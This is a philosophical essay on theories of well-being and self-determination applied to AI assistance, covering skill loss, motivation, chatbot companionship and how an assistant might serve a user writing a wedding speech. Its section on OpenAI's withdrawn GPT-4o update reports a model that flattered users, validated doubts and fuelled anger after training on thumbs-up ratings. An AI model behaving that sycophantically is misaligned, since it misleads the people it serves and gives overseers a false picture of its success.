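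These experiments last about an hour or a few lessons, and most test people immediately afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale of everyday AI use, and records of everyday use don't show what people learned. The experiments also used chatbots that waited for questions. Shen and Tamkin expect systems that carry out whole tasks on their own to leave people with even less understanding.

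### Skill, ownership and how well a life goes

A lower quiz score doesn't necessarily mean lower well-being. Most philosophers would count Sam's ability to program as good for him because of what he can do with it. A programmer who scores 50% on a Trio quiz and never uses Trio again seems to have lost nothing that matters, but a student who can't do fractions may be unable to learn algebra or anything that requires it. Raibley counts a person's disposition to succeed as part of her well-being, so on his view, if Sam values making programs, losing the ability would be bad for him even in a year when he makes none. Neither view implies that losing a skill is always bad for a person, and the experiments don't measure which skills the participants care about.

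Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's study reported enjoying the tasks a good deal, though the group without the AI assistant thought they had learned more. Some participants who used the assistant said they felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention. Psychologists have tested in other experiments whether such help makes later work duller.

A researcher could also ask people whether a piece of work feels like their own. This would help a hybrid theorist, because the feeling is close to the subjective condition. But the feeling can be mistaken. Ines may feel that the essay is entirely hers because it is about her street, and a modest programmer may feel no ownership of code she wrote herself. Bastani's students misjudged what they had got out of AI help. If Sam is proud of having worked out how to recognise a garden warbler, when in fact the AI system worked it out, his pleasure is like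 Aristotle's pleasure in his mistaken physics. Hurka would give it some value, but Kagan would not count it as enjoyment of a real achievement.

### When nothing is lost

Sam also asks the AI system to rename 3,000 recordings so that each file begins with its date. He has never wanted to do this himself, and he would have been bored and learned nothing he could use elsewhere. He wanted only the renamed files, so a hybrid theorist should say that he loses nothing when the system does the work. He may even gain, since he has a free evening. If the work were difficult enough, doing it himself could count as an achievement by Bradford's definition, but on joint necessity, effort that means nothing to him does him no good. Even a pluralist like Hooker could say that such an achievement is too trivial to matter.

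The answer is less clear when only one condition is missing. Sam might love sorting files, as Ajay loves his bedtime drink, or hate a worthwhile task, as Marta hates medicine. On theories that require both conditions, he still loses nothing by handing the work over. On theories where each condition counts on its own, he gives something up, though he may be right to do so.

Whether something is a chore also depends on the person and sometimes on the occasion. One man wants dinner on the table, and another wants to have cooked it for his daughter's birthday. A system that gives both the same meal does everything the first man wanted but only part of what the second did. Their requests may also be the same, since the second man may ask for dinner because he is tired and regret it when his daughter thanks him. An assistant would need to know what he values to tell the two cases apart. Whether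 it should then offer to help him cook instead depends on how to respect his request as well as on what is good for him.

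## Autonomy, competence and relatedness: a psychological theory with the same two parts

The man who wants to cook his daughter's birthday dinner would be doing something he had chosen, can do well, and does for a person he loves. According to self-determination theory, experiences of these kinds matter to everyone. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have worked on this psychological theory for more than four decades, and researchers now apply it to schools, workplaces, sport, health care and video games. Like a hybrid theory, it combines a short list of things that all people need with an account of what it is to endorse what one does.

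### Three needs

Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) define the three needs in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*. Autonomy is acting willingly and in line with one's goals and values, competence is feeling able and effective, and relatedness is feeling connected to others. Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A woman who gladly lets her sister plan their holiday is acting autonomously, while a teenager whose parents push him to make his own decisions may not be.

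Deci and Ryan define a basic psychological need as something that people find rewarding in itself, that helps them flourish when they have it and harms them when something blocks it, and that works this way across cultures and at every stage of development. Popularity does not meet this definition. Peters and colleagues think people want it because it makes them feel connected and capable, so it is at most a route to relatedness and competence.

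The needs resemble three of the five goods on Hooker's list, but they aren't the same.

| Need | Nearest good on Hooker's list | How someone could have one without the other |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy | A man feels that his choices are his own, but an advertiser has manipulated him |
| Competence | Significant achievement | A novelist writes a great book and feels like a failure |
| Relatedness | Friendship | A woman feels close to colleagues who secretly despise her |

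Hooker's goods depend partly on how things really are, but psychologists usually measure the needs by asking people how things feel. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, describe relatedness as "genuine connection with others", which the despised colleague would lack. But their questionnaire can't detect this, because she would sincerely agree that the people she cares about care about her. The theory as psychologists test it is therefore closer to a list of good experiences, all of which Nozick's machine could supply, than to a list of good things.

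### From pressure to endorsement

Deci and Ryan also place motives on a scale according to how far a person endorses what she is doing. Suppose Paula, a nurse, is taking an online Spanish course. She might have any of the motives below, and each resembles something in the philosophical debate.

| Type of motivation | Paula studies because | A philosophical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| External | The hospital will cut her bonus if she doesn't | Ruth, who prays to avoid a fine |
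| Introjected | She would be ashamed to give up | Raibley's example of a desire that a person doesn't identify with |
| Identified | She thinks it matters to speak to patients in their own language | Dworkin's endorsement |
| Integrated | It also fits the other things she values | Tiberius's values that a person can fulfil together |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys it | Kagan's enjoyment, if Spanish is worth enjoying |

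Motives near the top of the table are "controlled" and those near the bottom are "autonomous". The threat to her bonus can motivate Paula strongly, but on this theory that kind of motivation does little for her well-being. Identified and integrated motives are almost as good for her as enjoyment, so she can benefit from studying irregular verbs without enjoying them.

Experiments suggest that pressure and payment can change what people enjoy. Peters and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Deci and others that pooled 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in an activity, finishing it or doing it well made people less interested in the activity for its own sake, while positive feedback made them more interested. This gives some support to Dworkin's suspicion of threats. It also suggests that parents who pay a child to practise the piano may reduce the child's own interest in playing.

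But Deci and Ryan don't give endorsement the role that Dworkin does. Under his constraint, speaking Spanish adds nothing in itself to Paula's life if she sees no value in it. On self-determination theory, she can feel more and more capable while resenting the hospital that made her enrol, so her need for competence is met while her need for autonomy is frustrated. Endorsement is part of autonomy, which is only one of the three needs, so the other two can count without it. Pressure may still make it harder for Paula to feel capable or connected, but the theory's structure is more like Hooker's than Kagan's.

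### Do people benefit from what they don't want?

If everyone needs relatedness, Ann's aunt can now argue that closeness to other people is good for Ann whether or not Ann cares about it, just as vitamin C is. Some psychologists reject this and think people benefit mainly from meeting the needs that they or their culture have learned to value.

Chen and colleagues tested the two views against each other. The logic of the test is easiest to see in a formula. Let *S* be how far a person's need is satisfied, *V* how much she values satisfying it, and *W* her well-being as the questionnaires measure it. Then, leaving out the other things that affect *W*:

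*W* = *a* + *bS* + *cV* + *d*(*S* × *V*)

A one-point rise in *S* goes with a rise of *b* + *dV* in well-being. The coefficient *d* is positive if people benefit more from satisfying a need the more they value it, and zero if the benefit is the same however much they value it. The amplifying formula for Ajay's drink and Marta's discovery, E + G + ½EG, has the same form, but its ½ was made up, whereas the psychologists estimated *d* from data.

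| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 324 high-school pupils in China and 359 first-year psychology students in Belgium | 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Peru and Belgium, half of whom supplied the data for the main tests |
| Strength of the need | How important it is to the person | How much more of it the person would like |
| Well-being | Self-esteem and few depressive symptoms | Life satisfaction and vitality |
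| *d* for autonomy | 0.01 (p = 0.91) | 0.07 (p = 0.09) |
| *d* for relatedness | 0.05 (p = 0.37) | −0.04 (p = 0.23) |
| *d* for competence | −0.02 (p = 0.72) | 0.01 (p = 0.87) |

None of these figures differs significantly from zero. In Chen and colleagues' second study, how much people wanted a need met also made no significant difference to the link between having that need frustrated and depressive symptoms. The overall links between needs and well-being didn't differ significantly between countries either. Chen and colleagues conclude that people benefit from meeting a need even if they don't value or desire it.

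This is less direct evidence against the resonance constraint than it seems, because the constraint is about people who don't care about a thing at all, and there were few of them in the sample. In the first study, the average importance people gave to each need ranged from 3.93 to 4.68 on a 1-to-5 scale. If people have to care only a little about relatedness to benefit from it, and nearly everyone in the sample cares at least that much, caring more will make no difference and *d* will be close to zero.

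The second study has more variation, but its questions measure something else. The researchers asked people how much they would like certain changes in their lives, such as feeling more liked and accepted by those they care about. Someone who treasures her close friends might say she doesn't want this change. People whose needs were already satisfied tended to want such changes less. A low score may therefore come from a person who has enough, rather than from one who is indifferent, like Ann.

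The items that measure satisfaction also measure the attitudes that the resonance constraint requires. To score highly on relatedness in the second study, a person has to agree with statements such as "I experience a warm feeling with the people I spend time with". Ann, who feels no warmth toward her relatives, would get a low score however kind they are. The study can't show that a thing benefits people who feel nothing for it, because it doesn't count them as having the thing.

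It bears on the version of the constraint that requires valuing. A person may feel warmth among her friends yet think closeness is unimportant, as Disgruntled Dick does when his daughter gets in touch. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research by Carvallo and Gabriel, in which people who avoid close relationships and attach little importance to them still benefited when they felt connected. They also suggest that someone whose need goes unmet for years may stop valuing it. If that is how Ann came to think little of families, her low opinion is weak evidence that a good family would do nothing for her. These findings fit Fanciullo's requirement of positive feeling better than Dorsey's requirement of valuing.

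The results for relatedness were mixed. In the first study, it had no significant link with well-being after the researchers took autonomy and competence into account (0.04, against 0.36 and 0.41). In the second, relatedness predicted both life satisfaction and vitality, while competence predicted only vitality. The Chinese pupils' answers to the three autonomy questions were also too inconsistent with one another to be a reliable measure, which is partly why the researchers wrote a new questionnaire for the second study.

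Other psychologists have found that the strength of a need does matter. Some of them measure it by asking people to tell stories about pictures, which may reveal motives that people don't report. According to Chen and colleagues, people with weak motives in this research benefited from satisfying the matching need, but less than people with strong ones. The difference appeared in particular activities, such as how absorbed people became in a sports course, not in their general well-being. The amplifying formula would predict roughly this result for the sports course. Results on the question have remained inconsistent, so the four-country study gives some reason to doubt that people benefit only from what they value, but it doesn't refute that view.

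### A Spanish course at six levels

Designers of technology have taken up the three needs because they seem to offer a goal other than getting people to use a product more. Peters and colleagues call their version METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). Their main idea is that a product can satisfy a need at one level of a person's life while frustrating it at another, so designers should look at several levels, or "spheres". One of their examples is an online language course.

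| Sphere | What it covers | Paula's course |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Deciding to start | The hospital told her to enrol, but she had wanted to learn Spanish for years |
| Interface | Controls, layout, navigation | Everything is clear, and she feels capable |
| Task | Vocabulary, translation, making sentences | She likes the exercises and hasn't missed a day in two months |
| Behaviour | Learning Spanish | She can't follow a patient who is describing his pain |
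| Life | Her well-being overall | She stays up late to avoid breaking her run of days, and has stopped seeing friends |
| Society | People who don't use the course | The hospital dismisses its interpreters |

If the company that sells the course looked only at the interface and the tasks, it would think the course was very good for Paula. The lower rows show that the course makes her feel she is learning Spanish without teaching her much of it, and that it takes up evenings she used to spend with people she likes. A designer who saw all six rows might replace the daily run with practice conversations and make it easy to skip a day.

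Peters and colleagues provide a questionnaire for most of these levels. The one about life as a whole, TENS-Life, includes the statement "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". Paula's answer would reflect her own judgement of how the course fits into her life, so METUX can be used to distinguish a product she is absorbed in from one she would endorse using. Peters and colleagues don't expect every product to make a difference at this level. A very good egg timer may make someone feel like a better cook, but it won't change how satisfied she is with her life.

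METUX doesn't require anyone to judge whether an activity is worth doing. An app for people who love to count blades of grass could score as well as a Spanish course if it made its users feel free, capable and connected to one another. Wall and Sobel could accept this, at least if nobody claims that counting grass is as good an occupation as nursing. Kagan couldn't, because he thinks well-being requires that the things a person enjoys be good. A company might consider this neutrality an advantage, because its designers don't have to decide which of their customers' hobbies are worthwhile.

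It is harder to accept the claim by Peters and colleagues that the needs are "always safe targets for design" because nobody can feel too willing, too capable or too connected. Perhaps nobody wishes she felt less capable, but the feeling is a safe target only if the ability comes with it. A nurse who overestimates her Spanish may misunderstand a patient, and the Turkish students who copied answers from a chatbot without noticing that they had learned less would have been better off with less confidence.

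Peters and colleagues describe their questionnaires as first versions that need more testing. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* points out that nobody had yet validated the model itself, and reports that need satisfaction at the interface and task levels predicted students' engagement, learning and well-being. This supports part of the model, but the levels above those two matter most in Paula's case.

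### Boredom after the AI has helped

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a spillover of this kind from one task to the next, and summarized their work in Harvard Business Review. In four studies, more than 3,500 people did office work such as brainstorming, drafting emails and writing Facebook posts. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for their first task and no AI for their second, while others did both without help.

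People produced better work with the AI. Their performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when they moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed much the same among people who had worked without AI throughout.

Wu and colleagues explain this partly by the loss of a sense of control, meaning the feeling of being the main agent of one's work. The AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. This explanation is plausible for the first task but fits the second less well, because people were bored when they worked alone again, even though their sense of control had returned. Perhaps the second task seemed slow after the first.

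The article also treats the returning sense of control as a return of autonomy. Peters and colleagues warn against equating control with autonomy, because a person can willingly give up control. If Paula asks an AI to write a routine email so that she can get back to her patients, she has less control over the wording, but she is doing what she thinks best. To find out whether AI help frustrates autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, a researcher would have to ask people whether they endorsed handing over the work.

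Still, the finding complicates the judgement that Sam loses nothing when an AI system renames his 3,000 recordings. He loses nothing in that task, but if he then finds an evening of listening to birdsong duller than he otherwise would have, he has lost something that neither he nor the system would detect by looking at the files. Wu and colleagues also warn of disengagement and burnout, but their participants did two short tasks, so this is a guess about what happens over months.

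*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people who take a passive role in the early, creative stage of writing with AI can end up less satisfied and produce worse work, and that this may hurt better writers more.

In one primary school, by contrast, *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* found that pupils whose science reading included guidance and discussion from an AI became more interested in reading for its own sake than pupils who had the usual lessons. The two groups weren't randomly assigned and one teacher taught both, so other differences may explain some of the gain. Even with the AI, the pupils did the reading themselves, whereas many of the office workers had the AI do the writing.

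### Feeling cared for by a chatbot

AI systems seem least able to meet the need for relatedness. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person wrote the messages in both sessions. Students gave the "human" higher median ratings for relatedness, support for autonomy and enjoyment, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. Some found the "human" tutor more stressful, because they didn't want to make mistakes in front of a person.

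The students who thought that nobody cared were talking to a person who may well have cared. A lonely man who feels that his chatbot cares about him may be in the reverse position, feeling cared for by something that does not care. A theorist who requires both the care and the feeling would say that neither the students nor the man gets the full good of being cared for. But a relatedness questionnaire would record the man's need as met.

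Such cases may be common. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students who began with less relatedness reported getting more of it from chatbots, though the paper warns against concluding that chatbots can replace classmates or teachers. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people used language models to support all three needs, such as by learning to manage stress or thinking through a moral problem. It adds that the system also constrains the reflection it makes possible, so users may be less self-directed than they feel. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) linked their dependence on chatbots to a decline in their own abilities. In METUX's terms, they gained competence in the task but lost it in their lives.

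### Causes, signs or parts of a good life

Chen and colleagues compare the needs to nutrients, and Peters and colleagues place them between a product and the well-being it produces. Taken literally, these descriptions make the needs causes of well-being rather than constituents of it. Self-determination theory would then be compatible with almost any philosophical theory of well-being. A hedonist, for example, could say that people need friends because friends make life pleasant.

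We could instead treat feeling capable and connected as part of what it is for a life to go well. Suppose Paula's needs were better met but her vitality and life satisfaction stayed the same. She would already be better off on this reading, but not yet on the causal one. We can't settle which reading is right by correlating scores for need satisfaction with scores for vitality and life satisfaction.

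Satisfaction of the needs may also be a sign of well-being. Someone in good spirits is likely to describe herself as capable and her friends as warm, whatever caused her mood. Some questions about the needs also nearly overlap with questions about well-being. A person who agrees that she feels like a failure because of her mistakes is reporting a frustrated need, and perhaps also depression. Chen and colleagues surveyed students once, and say that they can't draw causal conclusions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, on AI companions, likewise says that its design shows only what varies together. *Aging with AI companionship* is less careful, and reports "significant positive effects" of the needs on older people's mental well-being on the basis of a statistical model.

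Research on technology has also used the theory selectively. According to *Generative AI and student motivation*, a review of studies that apply the theory to education, most researchers rely on questionnaires and few examine the different types of motivation. They have paid more attention to the list of needs than to the scale of endorsement, the part of the theory that would show whether students endorse their use of AI.

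Some researchers have replaced human users with language models. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had language models play seven people who had just learned of a relative's dementia and ask four chatbots for help. Another language model then rated the conversations, partly for how well the chatbots had supported basic psychological needs. This method avoids exposing distressed people to a bad chatbot, and it revealed faults that are visible in a transcript, such as offering solutions before exploring the situation. But the theory is about what people need, and the simulated users had no such needs for the chatbots to meet.

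Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) registered an experiment that avoids some of these problems in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*. They randomly pair people with a human or an AI co-worker, ask them about the three needs, and then see who is willing to repeat the task without pay. This willingness is better evidence of motivation than a rating on a scale, though someone may happily repeat a task that does her little good.

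## A request to an AI assistant: can it respect both what a user wants and what is good for them?

A request for a wedding speech can be as ambiguous as the tired father's request for dinner, because guests expect the speaker's own words. Suppose Leah tells an AI assistant only, "Write a speech for my sister's wedding on Saturday." The assistant could write five minutes of warm, general remarks about sisters. It could also ask for stories about the bride, Dana, and build a speech around them, or interview Leah and help her write the speech herself.

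Which of these is best for Leah depends partly on what makes her life go well. Whether the assistant may act on the answer is a separate question, as it was for the officials who made Ruth pray. We can start with a designer who cares only about Leah's well-being and wants to turn a theory of it into a rule for the assistant.

### Five rules for one speech

On a desire-satisfaction rule, the assistant gives Leah what she wants. Her request is good evidence of that, but the assistant has to know what she wants the speech for. She may want to make Dana cry, to make the guests laugh, or to get through Saturday without embarrassment, and these call for different speeches. If the rule counts only informed desires, the assistant also has to know what she would want if she vividly imagined standing up and reading out someone else's words.

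On an objective-list rule, the assistant looks for goods such as the five on Hooker's list. Writing a wedding speech is hardly a significant achievement for most people, but Leah might grow closer to her sister Dana by spending an evening thinking about what Dana means to her. So the assistant has a reason to encourage Leah to write the speech, even if she doesn't care about writing it. Pleasure and autonomy are also on the list, so the assistant has less reason to encourage her if she would hate the evening or feel bullied into it. The assistant needs to know her circumstances, such as how much time she has, and its designer has to decide how to weigh the goods against each other.

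Under joint necessity, writing the speech is good for Leah in itself only if it is both worth doing and something she would enjoy or care about. The assistant has to find out her attitude, and the designer has to decide which activities are worth doing. If she is indifferent, she loses nothing when the assistant does the writing.

A rule drawn from Wall and Sobel's robust hybrid requires the most information, because it counts both worthwhile things that Leah doesn't care about and things she likes that have no special merit. The assistant has to know her tastes, the designer has to judge what is worthwhile, and someone has to weigh her tastes against that judgment.

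On a value-fulfilment rule like Tiberius's, the speech matters because of how it fits with the things Leah values over time, which probably include being a good sister. A finished speech would get in the way if being a good sister means finding the words herself, but would help if it means keeping their mother calm and not spoiling the dinner with a bad speech. The assistant has to know what she values, what she counts as success, and what else she has to do this week.

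The table applies the rules to three versions of Leah, on the assumption that writing a speech for one's sister is mildly worthwhile and that alphabet rhymes ("A is for the allotment where they met") have no special merit.

| | Has a free week and doesn't care who writes it | Is tired tonight, but would be sorry not to have written it | Wants an alphabet rhyme because she likes them | Must the designer judge what is worthwhile? |
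|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire satisfaction | Write it | Write it, if only tonight's desires count | Write the rhyme | No |
| Objective list | Encourage her to write some of it | Help her write it | Write the rhyme, for the pleasure | Yes |
| Joint necessity | Write it | Help her write it | Her own good gives no reason to | Yes |
| Robust hybrid | Some reason to encourage her | Help her write it | Write the rhyme | Yes |
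| Value fulfilment | Write it | Help her write it | Write the rhyme, unless it gets in the way of something she values | Not in principle |

The rules agree more often than the table suggests, because its columns cover the cases where they disagree. No rule favours making up a childhood memory, since Leah has to give the speech in front of people who were there. Whichever theory the designer accepts, the assistant should ask for some facts about Dana. If the wedding starts in an hour and Leah has been up all night with a sick child, every rule favours writing the speech at once. If she has already written it and wants the spelling checked, every rule favours doing that.

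The first column depends on the resonance constraint. The third column shows that joint necessity has the same problem with a harmless rhyme as with Ajay's bedtime drink.

The last column matters more for an assistant than for a friend. If Nina tells Bob that families are more important than law firms, he hears one person's opinion and can ask someone else. But an opinion about wedding speeches held by the assistant's designer would reach everyone who asked the assistant for a speech, and few of them would know that it had influenced what they got.

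### What Leah would approve of on reflection

A designer can try to avoid these judgements by aiming for reflective endorsement, the approval Leah would give after informed thought, rather than her approval when the speech appears on the screen.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its AI system, Claude, to behave. Anthropic distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and says it involves caring about people's "deep interests and intentions". It also wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". These two ideas fit together if a person's deep interests are whatever she would settle on after thinking about them, but they can conflict if her deep interests are things that are good for her whatever she thinks. The two phrases leave unclear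 which Anthropic means.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose "value-stewardship agents", which would distinguish a user's fleeting wants from the "durable values that users would endorse upon reflection". They worry that an assistant that maximises the desires a user expresses will reinforce impulses she would later reject.

Reflective endorsement handles the case of the tired Leah well, since she would reject her midnight request on reflection. It also lets her have her rhyme if she would stand by it, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether speech-writing is worthwhile. But it isn't a theory of well-being, because Leah could endorse a sacrifice. She might decide after careful thought to stay up for three nights sewing Dana's dress, knowing that it will make her ill. For an assistant this may be an advantage, since people often ask for help with things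 they don't do for their own good.

The target is also vague. Leah could think the speech was mediocre and still be glad she delegated it, because that left her free to spend Friday evening with Dana. The designer therefore has to specify whether she should endorse the speech or the decision to delegate it. The timing matters too, because she might be delighted at midnight, uneasy on Saturday, and unable at 60 to remember who wrote it. Like the Channel swimmer with her logbook, she may give different answers at different ages.

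Users' earliest approval is the easiest to measure. Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a company can count the clicks. There is some evidence on whether those clicks are a good guide to what people later endorse.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

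OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

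Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the update because users had responded well, and now says this was the wrong decision. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

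OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed a focus on short-term feedback that did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This seems plausible, and the episode shows that people can prefer a version in a test that its makers regret within days. The episode is weaker evidence about what users came to think, because OpenAI doesn't report later asking the people who liked the update whether they had changed their minds. User feedback also helped prompt the company to withdraw the update, so the ratings weren't useless.

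Suppose Leah had written her own speech that weekend and asked ChatGPT for its opinion. If it had called a rambling draft the most moving thing it had ever read, she might well have clicked the thumbs-up. She would have thought less of that feedback two days later, when she gave the speech to 90 guests.

### Messages that people wished they hadn't sent

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this kind of regret in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and they think each person has to discover her own. Their view is therefore closer to Tiberius's than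 to Hooker's, and their definition doesn't depend on whether an activity is objectively worthwhile.

Losing a skill or deferring to someone else doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill but none of her power to act on her values. Similarly, Leah isn't disempowered just because an assistant wrote her speech, but she would be if the speech misrepresented what she feels about Dana.

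A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model screened out conversations with little bearing on the topic, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, including one for whether the user was handing over actions that involved her values. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves.

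The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of human raters, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is not a very demanding test on a four-level scale, since someone who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the truth in all but the severe cases. Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked, was also studying its own product with its own models. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

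| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had taken an action at odds with her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

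Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The difference between the last two rows matters just as much to a designer. Software made up about 40% of the conversations, so an assistant tuned to its typical user would suit someone who mostly wants working code. People asking about relationships are at greater risk, and Leah's situation is closer to theirs.

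The cases most like Leah's are those in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, usually to romantic partners, former partners or relatives, and then returned to the conversation to say they regretted it. The summaries include the quotations "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrative and not users' exact words. These people got what they had asked for, but some objected that the words weren't their own, which would also matter to Leah if she wanted the words to be hers.

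Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average where people had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, unsurprisingly, since the researchers often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret. But where people had apparently come to believe something false, the share was again above average. Most of them went on believing it, so they had nothing to regret.

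A company that trained its assistant on these ratings would get some warning about messages people regretted sending, but favourable signals about delusions. The people who leave ratings aren't typical, though, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trains on preferences and uses to score responses. On 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, the model neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged doing so. So the bias in raw ratings doesn't have to end up in the finished system, but this kind of training didn't reliably remove the behaviour either.

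These figures don't measure how often people who approve of an answer later regret it, because regret would be recorded only if they returned to the same conversation and said so. A direct test would give some people a finished wedding speech and help others write one, then ask everyone a month after the wedding whether they were glad of it. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of longer AI use, by Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Luettgau and colleagues (2025). Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological health or well-being, although people in Luettgau's trial readily followed the AI's personal advice, which is a kind of approval.

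### Asking people what they value

An assistant could find out what Leah values instead of predicting what she would endorse. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed a method for this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something she cares about for its own sake.

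Klingefjord and colleagues use a chatbot that interviews a person about a choice that meant something to her and asks what she paid attention to when making it. The chatbot leaves out the purely practical points and puts the rest on a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of the things she attends to. A card is more precise than a single word. In their example, "honesty" can become three different cards: one about qualifying claims when the evidence is weak, one about leaving room for the other person's view, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

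If Leah told the chatbot that she values family, it might ask about a time when she had to speak for someone she loved. She might remember her grandfather's funeral, where she looked for a detail that only the family would recognise. An assistant with that recorded on a card would ask her for a similar detail about Dana and might write a much better speech. It would also have some evidence that she cares where the words come from.

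Klingefjord and colleagues instead wanted to decide how one model should respond to everybody, so they also asked participants to compare cards. In each comparison, a participant judges which of two values is wiser in a given context. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other in that context, for instance because the wiser value makes clear what was important about the other. The comparisons form a "moral graph", from which the method picks out the wisest values for each context. In a trial with 500 Americans on divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Nearly as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest.

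These are impressive figures for abortion, but they measure approval shortly after a conversation with a chatbot, and the studies of thumbs-up ratings give us reason to treat that with caution. The graph would also guide an assistant differently from Leah's own card. Suppose participants judged that speaking from the heart is wiser at a wedding than entertaining the guests. An assistant following the graph would lean towards a heartfelt speech, though Leah wants people to laugh. The judgement about what is worthwhile comes from 500 strangers rather than the designer, so from her side the result is rather like an objective list. Its advantage is that she could look up where the judgement came from, and she might come to agree with it.

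Edelman and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, build on it. They argue that preferences are a poor record of what people value, because a person who puts her career before her relationships shows the same preference whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean providing them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which specify what form a value must take without specifying which values people should have. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the assistant would ask which aspects of health she cares about and might learn that she wants to enjoy being active rather than improve her medical test results.

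Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. The comparison doesn't quite hold, because the models are also meant to separate values, such as love and responsibility, from "tastes, fleeting fads, addictions". Leah's fondness for alphabet rhymes is a taste, and Wall and Sobel would say that warrantless attitudes like this can make things good for her. An assistant that served only her values would therefore leave out part of her good. It could easily serve both by consulting her values when deciding whether to write the speech for her and her tastes when choosing the jokes. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and that few systems use it.

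They also propose that an intermediary acting for thousands of users pay an AI company according to how much those users benefited, judged by their own values, instead of by subscriptions or time spent. This would give companies a financial reason to build assistants whose help users later endorse, but also a reason to influence what users tell the intermediary.

### When the assistant guesses

An assistant that acts on what Leah *would* endorse, without asking her, can be paternalistic while appearing to defer to her. Suppose it infers that deep down she wants to write the speech herself, and sends her a list of writing exercises. Ruth's officials could make a similar claim about prayer. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system inferring people's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto what they do. Such a guess can be harder to challenge than an open appeal to an objective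 list. Leah can argue with the claim that sisters ought to write their own speeches, but she may never learn that the assistant has guessed what she really wants.

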